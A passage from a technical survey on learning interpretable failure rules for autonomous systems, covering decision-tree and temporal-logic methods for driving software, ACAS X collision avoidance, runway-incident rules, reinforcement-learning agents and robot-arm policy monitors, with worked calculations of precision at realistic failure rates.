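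The researchers chose these forms from faults they had seen in nearly a decade of testing more than 20 autonomous systems. To fit a question, the algorithm pairs nearby tests with opposite results and uses each pair's midpoint as an estimate of the boundary. It then looks for the formula that fits the largest group of midpoints and ignores the rest, which may belong to a different condition. After growing the tree, it removes questions that later ones have made unnecessary.

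The algorithm chooses new tests by how uncertain their results are. A test is uncertain if it lies close to known tests with the opposite result, or if it is far from any test that supports the predicted result. For the first kind of uncertainty, the algorithm computes

d(other) / (d(same) + d(other))

where d(same) is the distance to the nearest known test with the predicted result and d(other) is the distance to the nearest one with the opposite result. If both distances are 2, the value is 0.5, which is no better than a coin toss. If the nearest opposite result is 9 times as far away as the nearest supporting one, the value is 0.9. A second term lowers the confidence when d(same) is large, so the algorithm also explores empty regions where the current tree may be confidently wrong.

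Hutchison and colleagues compared ALO-Trees with an earlier method, Hierarchical Product Set Learning (HPSL). HPSL lists values for each field and assumes that the fault occurs whenever every field has a value from its list. It therefore cannot express a relation between fields. It also leaves gaps between values. For example, if a value of 64 is harmless and 128 triggers the fault, the list does not show what happens at 100.

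The comparison used faults from a confidential self-driving cargo convoy, the open-source autopilot ArduPilot, and Husky, a small ground robot. The measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on inputs that trigger the fault and on inputs that don't. ALO-Trees did better in all but two cases while running 35% to 50% fewer tests. One exception was a fault with nine relevant variables. The other was a fault that occurred whenever two inputs were not the sine and cosine of the same angle. Neither method could describe this fault. Valid pairs lie on a circle, which ALO-Trees can't express because none of its questions involve squared inputs.

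For one ArduPilot bug, the tree closely matched the lines of code that developers had changed to fix it. The researchers expect such a tree to help a programmer find the faulty code, but they did not test this with programmers.

The experiment also favored their method in one respect. They read the faulty code and rewrote each fault as a short Python function, which was easier to analyze and to connect to the test-choosing algorithm. Every test therefore had a definite result, and the boundaries followed the kind of conditions programmers write, which ALO-Trees was built to find.

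### Coding faults and learned components

In hand-written code, a condition such as "if width × height exceeds the limit" sets an exact boundary. A neural network has no such explicit condition, and its failures can depend on combinations of image details that nobody recorded as features, so a short formula in the recorded features may not describe where it fails.

Simulation adds another difficulty because tests can be flaky, meaning the same test can pass once and fail the next time. In *Automated Test Oracles for Flaky Cyber-Physical System Simulators*, Jodat, Gaaloul and colleagues (2025) ran each test ten times. The aircraft autopilot's results never changed, because its public model fixes all random elements. On a simple road, a conventional driving controller gave inconsistent results on 1.5% of tests, while DAVE2, a neural network that drives from camera images, did so on 33%. This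 is consistent with learned components having blurrier boundaries between pass and fail, but the environment can matter at least as much. In a busy town, the conventional controller was inconsistent on 21% to 79% of tests, depending on the requirement. *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) also found that flaky tests were common across five driving setups.

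Flaky tests limit how precise a failure rule can be. If a test fails in three out of ten runs, predicting that it will fail is right only 30% of the time, whatever threshold the rule uses. The rule can still be useful, because 30% may be far above the base rate, but it describes conditions where failure is more likely, not a sharp boundary between passing and failing.

The 2025 study also compared decision trees and rule learners with genetic programming, which starts from random formulas and repeatedly combines and changes the best ones. The most successful version scored each formula by

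matched failures / √(all failures × all matches)

This score equals the square root of precision × recall, so a formula needs both to be high to score well. The learned rules could also give no verdict, in which case testers would have to run the simulation. Across seven flaky test setups, genetic programming predicted 60% of results correctly on average, compared with 22% for decision trees and 11% for rule learners. Rule learners did poorly mostly because they left tests without a verdict, but the verdicts they did give were usually more accurate than those of the other methods.

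The same genetic method was right on 37% of tests for DAVE2 and 81% for the conventional controller on the same road. Rule learners did better on DAVE2, at 22%, than on the conventional controller, at 12%, so these results do not show that neural networks are always harder to describe. For both systems, Jodat and colleagues measured accuracy only on tests that gave the same result in all ten runs. This excludes the most difficult cases, including any near the boundary where the result varied from run to run.

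Short rules can describe a learned driving system almost as accurately as larger models. Yousefizadeh and colleagues fitted rules to the differences between two versions of InterFuser, a neural driving system. They needed about 29 rules with two conditions each, which had an average error of 0.71. Two collections of decision trees had errors of 0.68 and 0.67 but contained about 1,000 and 2,000 paths. Although the errors are close, all three models may have missed the same details. One of the short rules links worse behavior after the update to driving slowly with a pedestrian very close on the left.

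### Conditions that would have prevented a failure

An if-then rule can predict failures well without showing how to avoid them. In the made-up table, low throttle usually leads to failure, but test 5 fails with the throttle at 0.70 because the nose points down. If a flight has both problems, opening the throttle would not prevent the failure. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (2026) distinguishes between sufficient and necessary explanations of failed runs. The circumstances in a sufficient explanation are enough to produce the failure, but changing them may not prevent it. An explanation is necessary if removing the circumstances it describes does prevent the failure.

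*Towards Counterfactual Explanation and Assertion Inference for CPS Debugging* (Ghazal, Yusuf and Gaaloul, 2026) presents DeCaF, a tool that takes a failed test and searches for a small change to its inputs that makes it pass. DeCaF then runs the changed test in the simulator to check that it passes. In one example, a car's engine exceeds its limit of 4,750 revolutions per minute, and the resulting rule requires less throttle during two periods and harder braking during another. The best version of DeCaF repaired 82% of failed tests on average across three conventional control systems.

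DeCaF also needs a model to guide its search, and RIPPER was one of four candidates. RIPPER's accuracy varied widely across 13 requirements, so Ghazal and colleagues continued with random forests and model trees, which fit a small formula in each leaf. DeCaF's rules summarize the repairs it found, and the researchers do not claim that the system will always pass when the rules hold.

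## Aircraft collision avoidance: rules about events over time

Airliners carry a system that tracks nearby aircraft and, if a collision seems likely, tells the pilot to climb, descend or hold a vertical speed. This instruction, called an advisory, typically comes 20 to 40 seconds before the possible collision. ACAS X is the designated successor to TCAS, the system most airliners use now. Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretable Categorization of Heterogeneous Time Series Data*, analyzed simulated encounters between two aircraft equipped with an ACAS X prototype. An encounter counts as a failure if it ends in a near mid-air collision, where the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The outcome can depend on whether a pilot changes course a few seconds before or after an advisory, so the researchers needed rules about events during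 an encounter.

### Why a table of fixed features is not enough

Each encounter lasts 50 seconds, and the simulator records 77 attributes every second, such as vertical speeds, pilot commands and advisories. An ordinary decision tree needs one row per encounter, so each attribute at each second becomes a separate column, 3,850 in all. A rule that tests the climb rate at second 34 won't match an encounter in which the same climb happens at second 29.

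If testers replace the columns with summaries, such as the highest climb rate, they can no longer tell which events happened at the same time. The table shows five seconds from two made-up encounters, with vertical rates in feet per second.

| Second | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounter A: advisory active | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Encounter A: vertical rate | 10 | 10 | 8 | 1 | 0 |
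| Encounter B: advisory active | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Encounter B: vertical rate | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 | 10 |

Both encounters have three seconds of active advisory and the same lowest, highest and average vertical rate. But if the advisory is to climb, the aircraft in B obeys it, while the one in A levels off. Testers could add a column for this combination if they thought of it, but 77 attributes form 2,926 pairs, even before anyone chooses thresholds.

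Lee and colleagues also tried their method on recordings of eight Australian Sign Language words, which people sign at different speeds. An ordinary decision tree with a column for each moment identified 76% of the words correctly, compared with 99% for a tree whose tests could cover the whole recording.

### Questions about a whole encounter

Their trees use two operators from temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time. F means "at some point" and is true if a condition holds in at least one second. G means "at all times" and is true if the condition holds in every second. One example from the paper, with ∧ standing for "and", is

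F(advisory is active ∧ vertical rate < 2)

The computer checks both conditions at each second, and F makes the expression true if they hold together at least once. They did in encounter A, at seconds 4 and 5, but never in B. A program can translate the expression by replacing each symbol with a phrase, which gives "at some point, advisory is active and vertical rate is less than 2". This means that at some moment an advisory is active and the aircraft is climbing at less than 2 feet per second, flying level, or descending. Being able to translate the expression doesn't show whether people understand such statements correctly.

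A search through all strings of symbols would mostly produce nonsense, such as "advisory is active < 2". A grammar prevents this by listing the replacements that may be used to build an expression. The example above takes five steps:

1. A statement can become F(condition) or G(condition). Choose F(condition).
2. Replace "condition" with "condition ∧ condition".
3. Replace the left condition with the yes/no attribute "advisory is active".
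4. Replace the right condition with "number < constant".
5. Replace "number" with "vertical rate" and "constant" with 2.

For the ACAS X data, Lee and colleagues also matched constants to physical quantities, so the search compares headings with angles and vertical rates with values between −80 and 80 feet per second. They added operators, including "or", "not" and a count of the seconds in which a condition holds.

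A grammar guarantees that a rule is well formed, but not that it is true. In *Grammar-Constrained Refinement of Safety Operational Rules Using Language in the Loop*, Gaaloul, Ghazal and colleagues (2026) used language models to revise rules for a driving system within a grammar. They warn that a revision can obey the grammar and still overfit the observed runs, so they check each revision against recorded runs and earlier rules and treat the result as a hypothesis about operating conditions.

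### Trading impurity against length

The tree grows from the top, as usual, but at each split an algorithm searches the grammar for the expression with the lowest value of

f = w₁ × I + w₂ × N

I is the sum of the Gini impurities of the two resulting groups, N is the expression's length, counted as the number of nodes in its derivation, and the weights w₁ and w₂ balance the two. With weights of 1 and 0.01, for instance, an expression with impurity 0.30 and length 8 scores 0.38, which is better than the 0.40 scored by an expression with impurity 0.25 and length 15.

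CART weights each group's impurity by the group's size, but this formula adds the two impurities unweighted, which favors small, pure groups. Suppose 10 of 100 encounters are near-collisions. A narrow expression matches two encounters, both near-collisions, for a total impurity of 0 + 0.15 = 0.15. A broad one matches 12 encounters, eight of them near-collisions, for a total of 0.444 + 0.044, or about 0.49. The formula ranks the narrow expression higher because its total is lower, although the broad one matches four times as many near-collisions. With CART's weighting, the broad expression would have the lower impurity, 0.09 compared with 0.15.

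### How well the trees identify near-collisions

The data set contains 10,000 encounters, of which 863 were near-collisions. Lee and colleagues trained trees up to four questions deep on 70% of the encounters and tested them on the rest, repeating this with 20 random splits. Their best version had an accuracy of 95.9%, a precision of 0.855 and a recall of 0.905.

This precision and recall are averages over two classes, near-collisions and safe encounters, with equal weight for each. Safe encounters are much more common and easier to classify, so the averages are higher than the figures for near-collisions alone. The accuracy and the base rate of 8.63% make it possible to separate the two recalls:

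- (recall for near-collisions + recall for safe encounters) / 2 = 0.9053
- 0.0863 × recall for near-collisions + 0.9137 × recall for safe encounters = 0.9587

The calculation gives a recall of about 84% for near-collisions and 97% for safe encounters. The false-alarm rate is therefore about 3%, which gives a precision of about 72% for near-collisions. The last two columns of the table show the results of the same calculation for the other models.

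| Model | Accuracy | Published precision | Published recall | Precision, near-collisions only | Recall, near-collisions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree with temporal questions | 95.9% | 85.5% | 90.5% | about 72% | about 84% |
| Ordinary decision tree | 93.8% | 80.3% | 80.8% | about 64% | about 65% |
| Random forest | 92.5% | 89.6% | 57.8% | about 86% | about 16% |

The random forest, which combines 64 trees, missed about five in six near-collisions. Its accuracy does not reflect this, since a model that never predicts a near-collision would be right 91.4% of the time. Lee and colleagues say the forest did poorly because it selects attributes at random, and only a few of the many attributes are useful.

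Temporal questions clearly worked better than one column per second. The study did not include an ordinary tree with well-chosen summaries, which would have been a stronger baseline. The search algorithm made little difference. Genetic programming performed only slightly better than drawing random expressions from the grammar, so most of the benefit probably came from the grammar.

Near-collisions are also far more common in these data than in ordinary traffic, because the encounters come from stress testing. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes the technique, in which a reinforcement-learning algorithm chooses the pilots' maneuvers to bring about a near-collision, favoring maneuvers that are likely in real traffic. The algorithm found near-collisions from 18 of 100 starting situations. In a comparison with equal computing time, random simulation found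 none.

The same study cites a test of a later prototype on almost six million encounters from a model based on radar data. Only about 0.017% ended in near-collisions. At that base rate, the tree's precision would fall from 72% to about 0.5%, assuming the same recall and false-alarm rate, so it would make a poor warning system. Also, nobody can confirm that a condition with G held "at all times" until the encounter is over.

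### Three kinds of near-collision

Each path through the tree defines a category of encounters. One tree had 16 categories, six of which predicted near-collisions, and Lee and colleagues describe three of these six:

- In category 1, the aircraft stay at different altitudes for most of the encounter, then one suddenly climbs or descends toward the other. In one example, the climb rate spikes five seconds before the near-collision. The simulated pilots take five seconds to respond to an advisory, so probably no reasonable system could prevent this.
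- In category 5, the aircraft cross in altitude early on and start to move apart. ACAS X gives no advisory, to avoid an unnecessary alert, but the aircraft then maneuver back toward each other. By the time one pilot begins to follow the eventual advisory, less than five seconds remain.
- In category 6, one pilot receives an advisory before the other, and the aircraft cross in altitude before that pilot reacts. Following the advisories now brings them closer together, and a late correction does not prevent the near-collision.

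Categories 5 and 6 are more useful to developers because they involve the system's behavior, such as when it issues an advisory. Category 1 resembles the pedestrian crashes that no braking system could avoid.

The descriptions probably contain more information than the expressions. F and G only check whether a condition held at some point or at all times, so shuffling the seconds of an encounter would not change the result. A sequence such as "they cross, then turn back" therefore probably comes from the researchers looking at the flight paths. The paper presents the ACAS X categories in plots and prose but does not give the expressions behind them.

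### A rule based on two encounters

Category 1 contained only two encounters in this tree. Both were near-collisions, but this is weak evidence that the rule is precise. Even if only 22% of all matching encounters ended in near-collisions, a sample of two would contain only near-collisions about 5% of the time. The search also tried many expressions, with a formula that favors small, pure groups, so it could easily have found one that isolates two failures by coincidence.

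The better evidence for category 1 is its plausible mechanism, since a pilot who needs five seconds to respond cannot avoid a conflict that develops in less time. In the 2018 stress tests, Lee and colleagues sorted near-collisions from another prototype by hand and also found sudden late maneuvers and, as in category 6, altitude crossings during the pilot's delay. These findings support both patterns, although those tests also assumed a five-second delay. The researchers add that sudden maneuvers are even rarer in practice than their model predicts, partly because real pilots receive earlier traffic alerts.

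A rule based on two cases can therefore suggest further tests. Engineers could simulate several hundred late maneuvers, vary how late each one starts, and count the near-collisions. Until then, they have no good estimate of how often the pattern leads to failure.

Rules learned from two-aircraft encounters cannot describe failures that involve a third aircraft, however much data is collected. In some three-aircraft encounters in the 2018 tests, all three aircraft received the same climb-rate instruction. The systems coordinate in pairs, and each aircraft had received conflicting messages from the other two.

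### Order, deadlines and faulty recordings

Richer versions of temporal logic can express order directly. *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?* (Neider and Roy, 2025), a survey of methods that learn such formulas, describes the operators "next" and "until". *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (2026) uses "next" to require that a delivery robot start charging immediately after its battery runs low. *ScenicRules* (2026), a driving benchmark, adds time windows to F and G, so a rule can require an event within, say, five seconds.

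A richer language also makes overfitting easier. As Neider and Roy explain, a formula without a length limit can list the differences between individual passing and failing runs. Such a formula classifies every recorded run correctly but describes no general pattern. Many algorithms therefore look for the shortest formula that fits, which is computationally hard. According to *LTLf Learning Meets Boolean Set Cover* (2025), a tool called Scarlet cannot reliably learn formulas above size 15.

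Faulty recordings cause another problem, since a single wrong reading can make an "at all times" statement false. Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes (2026), in *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*, require a formula to agree with at least one version of a run that differs from the recording in at most a fixed number of readings. In tests, this recovered formulas closer to the true ones than an existing method did. But the number of possible versions grows quickly with the number of errors allowed. A recording with 3,850 yes/no readings has 3,851 versions if at most one reading is wrong, and more than 7 million if up to two are wrong.

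### Learning runway rules from incident reports

*World2Rules* (Wang, Patrikar and Scherer, 2026) learns rules about runway conflicts from written reports of real incidents and crashes. Under one rule, two aircraft are in conflict if one is landing on a runway that the other is crossing. The rule applies to any two aircraft and any runway because it describes a relation between them. Experts supply a fixed vocabulary of 13 terms, such as "is landing on", "is crossing" and "is the same runway as".

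The method has four stages:

1. A language model turns each report into facts in this vocabulary, and a model that can interpret images does the same for routine airport traffic. The system discards extractions that remain invalid after three attempts.
2. The system pairs each report with a routine scene. A program called Popper searches for logical rules that cover the incident but not the routine scene. If it finds none, the system discards the pair.
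3. The system combines the remaining pairs one at a time. It keeps a new pair only if Popper can still find rules that classify all the accepted examples correctly, though it may first drop some of the new pair's examples.
4. The system deletes any rule that covers fewer than 20% as many incidents as the rule with the widest coverage.

The last stage would usually remove a rule based on two incidents. If the broadest rule covers 50 incidents, every other rule must cover at least 10 to be kept. This threshold protects against errors in the extracted facts, but it can also delete a correct rule about a rare danger.

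The system learned 15 rules from 300 reports. Wang and colleagues tested them on 38 new scenarios, 28 real and 10 constructed, which contained 44 conflicts and 44 safe examples. The rules found 39 of the 44 conflicts (88.6%) with no false alarms. Their F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 94.0%, compared with 70.4% for rules written directly by GPT-4o, a language model from 2024. Rules learned by running Popper once on all the data, without the consistency checks, scored 50.8%.

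The false-alarm rate is uncertain, as in any small balanced test. Rules that wrongly flag 5% of safe scenes would still raise no false alarms about one time in ten. The researchers wrote the test facts by hand and confirmed that the 13 terms could express every scenario. The test therefore excludes errors in extracting facts from new scenes. It also excludes dangers that the vocabulary cannot describe, including those that depend on timing, because the rules describe a single moment.

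### Dangerous situations and system failures

The runway rules describe situations that are dangerous whoever is in control, while a failure rule describes where a particular system does badly. Crossing a runway in front of a landing aircraft is dangerous even if a particular automated taxiing system never does it because it always stops before an occupied runway. A software update can make a failure rule obsolete without affecting the runway rules. Precision also has a different meaning for the runway rules. It is the share of flagged situations that are real conflicts, and it does not measure how often any system causes or mishandles those conflicts.

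Testers could combine the two kinds of rule by using the runway rules to label a taxiing system's runs as passes or failures, then learning a failure rule that describes when the system gets into those conflicts.

Comparing two systems helps identify failures specific to one of them. In the 2018 stress tests, Lee and colleagues searched 2,700 starting situations for encounters in which ACAS X failed and TCAS did not. They found 28 near-collisions from 10 of the situations. The reverse search found 39 from 22 situations. In some of the ACAS X failures, the system alerted later than TCAS, a tendency that reduces unnecessary alerts but leaves less time to respond when aircraft climb or descend quickly.

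TCAS gives no advisories to maneuver below 1,100 feet above the ground when climbing or 900 feet when descending, mainly to avoid nuisance alerts (Wagner, 2026, *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*). ACAS Xa, the version for commercial airplanes, has the same limits. In the January 2025 collision near Washington, the airliner was below the limit, so its crew received a traffic warning but no instruction to maneuver. In simulations of ACAS Xa, lowering the limit to 300 feet reduced the risk of a near-collision by more than 90%. The US National Transportation Safety Board has asked the aviation regulator to evaluate whether lower limits are feasible.

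## Reinforcement-learning agents and robot arms: rules in the agent's internal terms

Rules about throttle settings or vertical rates need features that someone has listed in advance. Listing them is harder for an agent that acts on camera images, since an image contains thousands of pixel values that individually mean little. Testers can instead take the features from inside the agent. *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2022) builds failure rules from an agent's estimates of future reward. Such rules can fit the failures closely, but people have to translate them into readable terms.

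The study's method, STARLA, combines a genetic search for failures with decision trees. The researchers tried it on two standard practice problems:

- In Cart-Pole, a pole stands on a cart that moves along a track, and the agent pushes the cart left or right to keep the pole upright. A run ends when the cart is more than 2.4 units from the center, when the pole leans more than 12°, or after 200 steps.
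- In Mountain Car, a car with a weak engine starts in a valley and has to gather momentum to climb the hill on the right.

A Cart-Pole run fails only if the cart goes past the 2.4-unit limit. If the pole falls over, the run still counts as a pass, so the rules do not describe fallen poles. A Mountain Car run fails if the car crosses the left border.

### From reward estimates to a rule

Both agents use deep Q-learning. For each available action, a neural network estimates the total future reward the agent can expect, called the Q-value, and the agent takes the action with the highest Q-value.

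STARLA uses Q-values to merge similar states. It divides each Q-value by a bucket size d and rounds up. States whose rounded values match for every action become one abstract state. The table shows three made-up Cart-Pole states with d = 1.

| State | Q-value of pushing left | Q-value of pushing right | Rounded up |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 41.3 | 44.8 | 42 and 45 |
| B | 41.9 | 44.2 | 42 and 45 |
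| C | 42.1 | 44.3 | 43 and 45 |

A and B become one abstract state. C's Q-values are closer to B's than A's are, but C belongs to a different abstract state because 42.1 falls just over the edge of a bucket.

The bucket size strongly affects how accurately failures can be predicted. The Cart-Pole data contained about 250,000 different states. Very small buckets reduced these to 195,073 abstract states. A random forest trained to predict failures from them was right 63% of the time, about as often as a model that always predicts a pass. With d = 1, there were 1,035 abstract states and accuracy rose to 97%. With only four abstract states, accuracy fell to 77%.

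Each run then becomes a list of 1,035 ones and zeros, which record whether the run visited each abstract state. A decision tree can build rules from questions such as "did the run visit S12?" In temporal logic, a visit to S12 is written F(S12) and the absence of S5 is written G(not S5). The list does not record the order of the visits or how often each state occurred. Zolfagharian and colleagues also tried sequences of abstract states, but these improved accuracy only slightly.

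### Translating rule R1

One of the Cart-Pole rules, R1, is "not S5, and S12, and S23". A run matches R1 if it visits both S12 and S23 and never visits S5. The logic is simple, but a reader can't learn anything about the cart or pole from the rule, because S5, S12 and S23 are only labels for groups of Q-values.

To interpret R1, the researchers took the recorded failed runs that match the rule and collected all the states in them that belong to S12 or S23. Those runs never visit S5, so the researchers collected its states from the whole data set. For each group, they examined the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity, and used the median values to draw a typical cart and pole.

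In the drawings for S12 and S23, the cart is close to the right end of the track and the pole leans strongly to the right. The agent has to push the cart right to get it back under the pole, which takes the cart past the limit. In the drawing for S5, the cart is also on the right, but the pole leans only a little and the agent has enough room left to steady it. R1 therefore describes runs in which the cart gets close to the right end with the pole leaning outward, without ever being in the recoverable position shown for S5.

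This account of the failure is sensible but less exact than the rule. A median describes a typical state and does not show where the dangerous positions begin. The precision of R1 applies only to the version written in abstract states, so testers would have to separately measure the precision of a translated rule such as "position above 2 and angle above 8°". The translation is more trustworthy if the states within each group are physically similar, as Zolfagharian and colleagues report they were in the groups they checked.

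Rules in the agent's internal terms are poorly suited to an ODD. Nobody can tell before a run whether the agent will visit abstract state S12. Retraining the agent also changes its Q-values, so the same physical situation may then belong to a different abstract state.

Cart-Pole has only four physical variables, so a tree could have used them directly. The researchers chose abstract states partly because realistic environments can have much more complex variables. *TripleTree* (Bewley and Lawry, 2021) falls between these two approaches. Its tree divides the state space itself into regions where the agent's actions, its expected reward and the way the state changes are all similar.

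### Precision at realistic failure rates

The researchers trained the trees on equal numbers of failed and passed runs. They evaluated the trees by cross-validation, repeatedly training on most of the data and testing on the rest. The median precision and recall were 98.75% and 98.90% for Cart-Pole, and 96.25% and 93% for Mountain Car.

Because the data were balanced, the false-alarm rate follows from these figures:

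false-alarm rate = recall × (1 − precision) / precision

This gives 0.989 × 0.0125 / 0.9875, or about 1.25%, for Cart-Pole and about 3.6% for Mountain Car. The base-rate formula from the first section then gives the precision for other mixes of runs.

| Mix of runs | Cart-Pole precision | Mountain Car precision |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the runs fail | 98.75% | 96.25% |
| The agent's own failure rate in random testing (33% and 13%) | about 97% | about 80% |
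| One run in a hundred fails | about 44% | about 21% |

The Cart-Pole rules lose little precision at this agent's failure rate because the agent fails often. Random testing found an average of 1,789 failures in 5,441 runs. Zolfagharian and colleagues expect far fewer failures in real agents, whose designers can penalize failure heavily in the reward. If an agent failed once per hundred runs, 10,000 runs would produce about 99 correct matches and 124 false alarms.

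New runs can also reach situations that the rules have no terms for. When the researchers ran the Cart-Pole agent again, it reached an average of 209 abstract states that were not among the original 1,035. STARLA ignores these states, so the rules can't include them.

### Failures and passes from different sources

These calculations assume that the rules detect failures. But all the failed runs in the balanced data came from STARLA's search, and all the passed runs came from random testing, so a tree could score well by identifying which runs came from the search.

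Suppose a harmless abstract state, S40, occurs in 90 of 100 failed runs because the search bred many of them from the same parent, but in only 5 of 100 random runs that passed. The rule "the run visits S40" then has a precision of 90 / 95, or about 95%, and a recall of 90%. If S40 is equally common in random runs that fail and random runs that pass, the rule's precision on random runs is the base rate of failure, and its recall is 5%. Cross-validation would not reveal this problem, because every test portion contains runs from the same two sources, the search and the random runs. The base-rate formula would not reveal it either.

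Several parts of the search could leave traces of this kind:

- The search joins the beginning of one run to the end of another at a point where both are in the same abstract state. It also makes small changes to states, such as moving the cart slightly.
- One of its objectives is low reward, with a threshold of 70 in Cart-Pole. The agent earns one point per step, so a run below the threshold lasts less than 70 steps, while the agent's average is 124. Short runs probably visit fewer abstract states, and a tree could use the missing ones as a sign that a run came from the search.
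- Another objective is a high probability of failure according to a random forest, which uses the same present-or-absent features as the tree. Some of the failures are therefore in the data because those features make them easy to recognize.
- STARLA replays the runs it has built to check them. If the agent picks an unexpected action, STARLA shows it the state from the constructed run in place of the simulator's current state. The researchers consider this acceptable because the two states are usually very similar.

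This doesn't prove that the published rules are about the source. R1 has a convincing physical explanation, which a rule about the search would probably lack. But R1 is only one rule, and the tree's precision depends on all of them. Random testing had already produced well over a thousand Cart-Pole failures, enough to test the rules on random runs alone.

A follow-up, *SMARLA* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023), comes closer to this check. It builds a runtime monitor from the same kind of abstract states. The monitor was trained and tested on random runs, so the failures and passes came from the same source in their natural proportions. It is a random forest, which gives no short rules, but its results show how well the features work without the search. The table gives the results for 1,000 test runs per agent, with precision calculated from the counts.

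| Agent | Failures caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole | 99 of 99 | 11 | 90% |
| Mountain Car | 132 of 132 | 2 | 99% |
| Highway driving | 40 of 59 | 46 | 47% |

Abstract states clearly carry information about failure in the two simple problems, but the results are much weaker for highway driving, where the agent has to avoid other cars. The reported precision of about 96% for this agent mostly reflects the safe runs, because it is an average weighted by the number of safe and unsafe runs, and there were 16 times as many safe ones.

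A monitor also has to work while the run is unfinished, so it could not use R1's condition that the run never visits S5. SMARLA updates its estimated probability of failure at every step, using the abstract states visited so far. Its warnings came about 104 steps before the failure on average in Cart-Pole, but only about three steps before the collision in highway driving.

### Named features inside a robot policy

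*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) presents MIND, a method for monitoring policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot arm movements. MIND avoids labels such as S12, which don't describe what they stand for. At each step, the layers of the policy's network produce long lists of numbers called activations. A single activation usually mixes several things, so no simple name fits it.

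MIND therefore trains a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each list as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary. These patterns serve as the features. For the policy OpenVLA, each list has 4,096 numbers and the dictionary has 16,384 patterns, with about 50 active at a time.

The names come from a fixed list of concepts, such as "bowl grasped" or "gripper closing next", and the simulator records when each is true. A feature can take a concept as its name if three conditions hold:

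- the concept is true at least 90% of the time the feature is active;
- the feature is active at least 5% of the time the concept is true;
- the feature has been active at least 50 times.

If several concepts qualify, Ahmed and colleagues name the feature after the one with the highest recall. They then test the name on attempts they didn't use to choose it. The name must meet the same conditions again, and the feature must be active in at least five of these attempts, with no single attempt supplying more than half of the cases. Each name is therefore a rule with its own precision and recall on new data. When the researchers shuffled the concept labels as a control, no name passed.

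Even an accurate name doesn't establish what a feature does, so the researchers forced single features to a high value while the policy controlled a simulated arm. In OpenVLA, this moved the arm in the named direction for 12 of 14 motion concepts. In another policy, π0.5, it moved the arm along the named axis but in the opposite direction. For example, forcing the feature named for forward movement along one axis reduced the share of steps with that movement from 36% to 6%.

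### How well MIND detects failures

For each named feature, the monitor records whether it is active, how much of the time it has recently been active, and how often it has switched on and off. It combines these numbers into a failure score and raises an alarm when the score stays above a threshold for three frames in a row.

The next table uses AUROC to compare MIND with a similar monitor that reads the full, unnamed activations. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen failed attempt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the proportion of attempts that fail does not affect AUROC.

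| Policy | Named features | Full activations |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, three groups of simulated tasks | 1.00, 0.89, 0.92 | 1.00, 0.91, 0.92 |
| LingBot-VLA, two simulated tasks | 0.58, 0.72 | 0.60, 0.63 |
| π0.5, simulated tasks | 0.991 | 0.988 |
| π0.5, two tasks on a physical robot | 0.70, 0.60 | 0.74, 0.61 |

The monitor loses little accuracy when it is restricted to named features, and most of the differences are too small to matter. On the simulated π0.5 tasks, MIND caught 99% of failures and raised false alarms on 3% of successful attempts, compared with 95% and 6% for a monitor using the full activations. Its median alarm came 10 steps after the attempt started to go wrong, compared with 25 steps using the full activations.

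The researchers had moved and rotated objects until about 30% of the π0.5 attempts failed. If only one attempt in a hundred failed, about a quarter of the alarms would be correct at a 3% false-alarm rate. On the physical robot, the figures in the table are compatible with guessing. The operator stopped each failing attempt about two seconds after it went wrong, so few frames showed the failure.

MIND has a problem similar to STARLA's source problem. Failed attempts usually last longer than successful ones, so a monitor could detect failures simply by measuring time. Ahmed and colleagues tested this with a rule that raises an alarm once an attempt outlasts 95% of successful ones. Its median alarm came 49 to 158 steps after the failure began, compared with 10 to 28 for MIND. For LingBot-VLA, they scored only the opening frames, where an attempt's length can't indicate whether it will fail.

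### An internal account of a failure

When the gripper closes just short of a bowl, someone watching the robot cannot tell whether the policy's estimate of the bowl's position was wrong or the policy started to close the gripper too soon. If the feature for "gripper closing next" is active while the one for "gripper near bowl" is not, MIND reports an early decision to close. A language model then describes this in a short note, using only the monitor's record.

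A failure rule about external conditions might instead be "the arm fails more often when the bowl is over 10 cm from its usual place". An operator could check this before the robot moves and use it to limit where the robot works. MIND's account is available only during an attempt and requires access to the network. It also describes a single attempt, so there is no count of matching runs for calculating precision. But it may help a developer decide what to fix, since the same misplaced bowl could cause either a wrong position estimate or a badly timed grasp.

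MIND selects the concepts for its account differently depending on the type of monitor. With a linear score, it can calculate exactly how much each concept contributed to an alarm. This calculation does not work for the tree-based version, which produced the π0.5 results in simulation.

The accounts are much less reliable than the alarms. On OpenVLA, 85% to 89% of the language model's answers about an attempt agreed with the monitor's record, but the accounts gave the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 cases. They were right for a third of the detected π0.5 failures in simulation and for 3 of the 8 stove-task failures that the researchers could check on the physical robot. A mechanical rule applied to the same record did about equally well, so Ahmed and colleagues attribute the errors mainly to concepts missing from the list.

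A feature can be named "bowl grasped" even if it is inactive for up to 95% of the time a bowl is in the gripper. Its inactivity is therefore weak evidence that the policy failed to register a grasp, unless the feature is usually active at that stage of successful attempts. MIND does make this comparison with successful attempts.

### Trees that explain a safety shield

If engineers have a model of how the environment behaves, they can calculate which situations are risky without collecting failed runs. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) does this for shields, which block an agent's unsafe actions. The method computes the risk of every action in every state of the model. A decision tree then sorts the states into four groups: safe, critical (only some actions have acceptable risk), dangerous (no action does) and unsafe (the safety requirement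 is already violated).

The tree uses readable conditions. In one example, a state is critical because an obstacle is between 3 and 10 m away. A second tree shows that only braking is allowed because the distance is less than 5 m.

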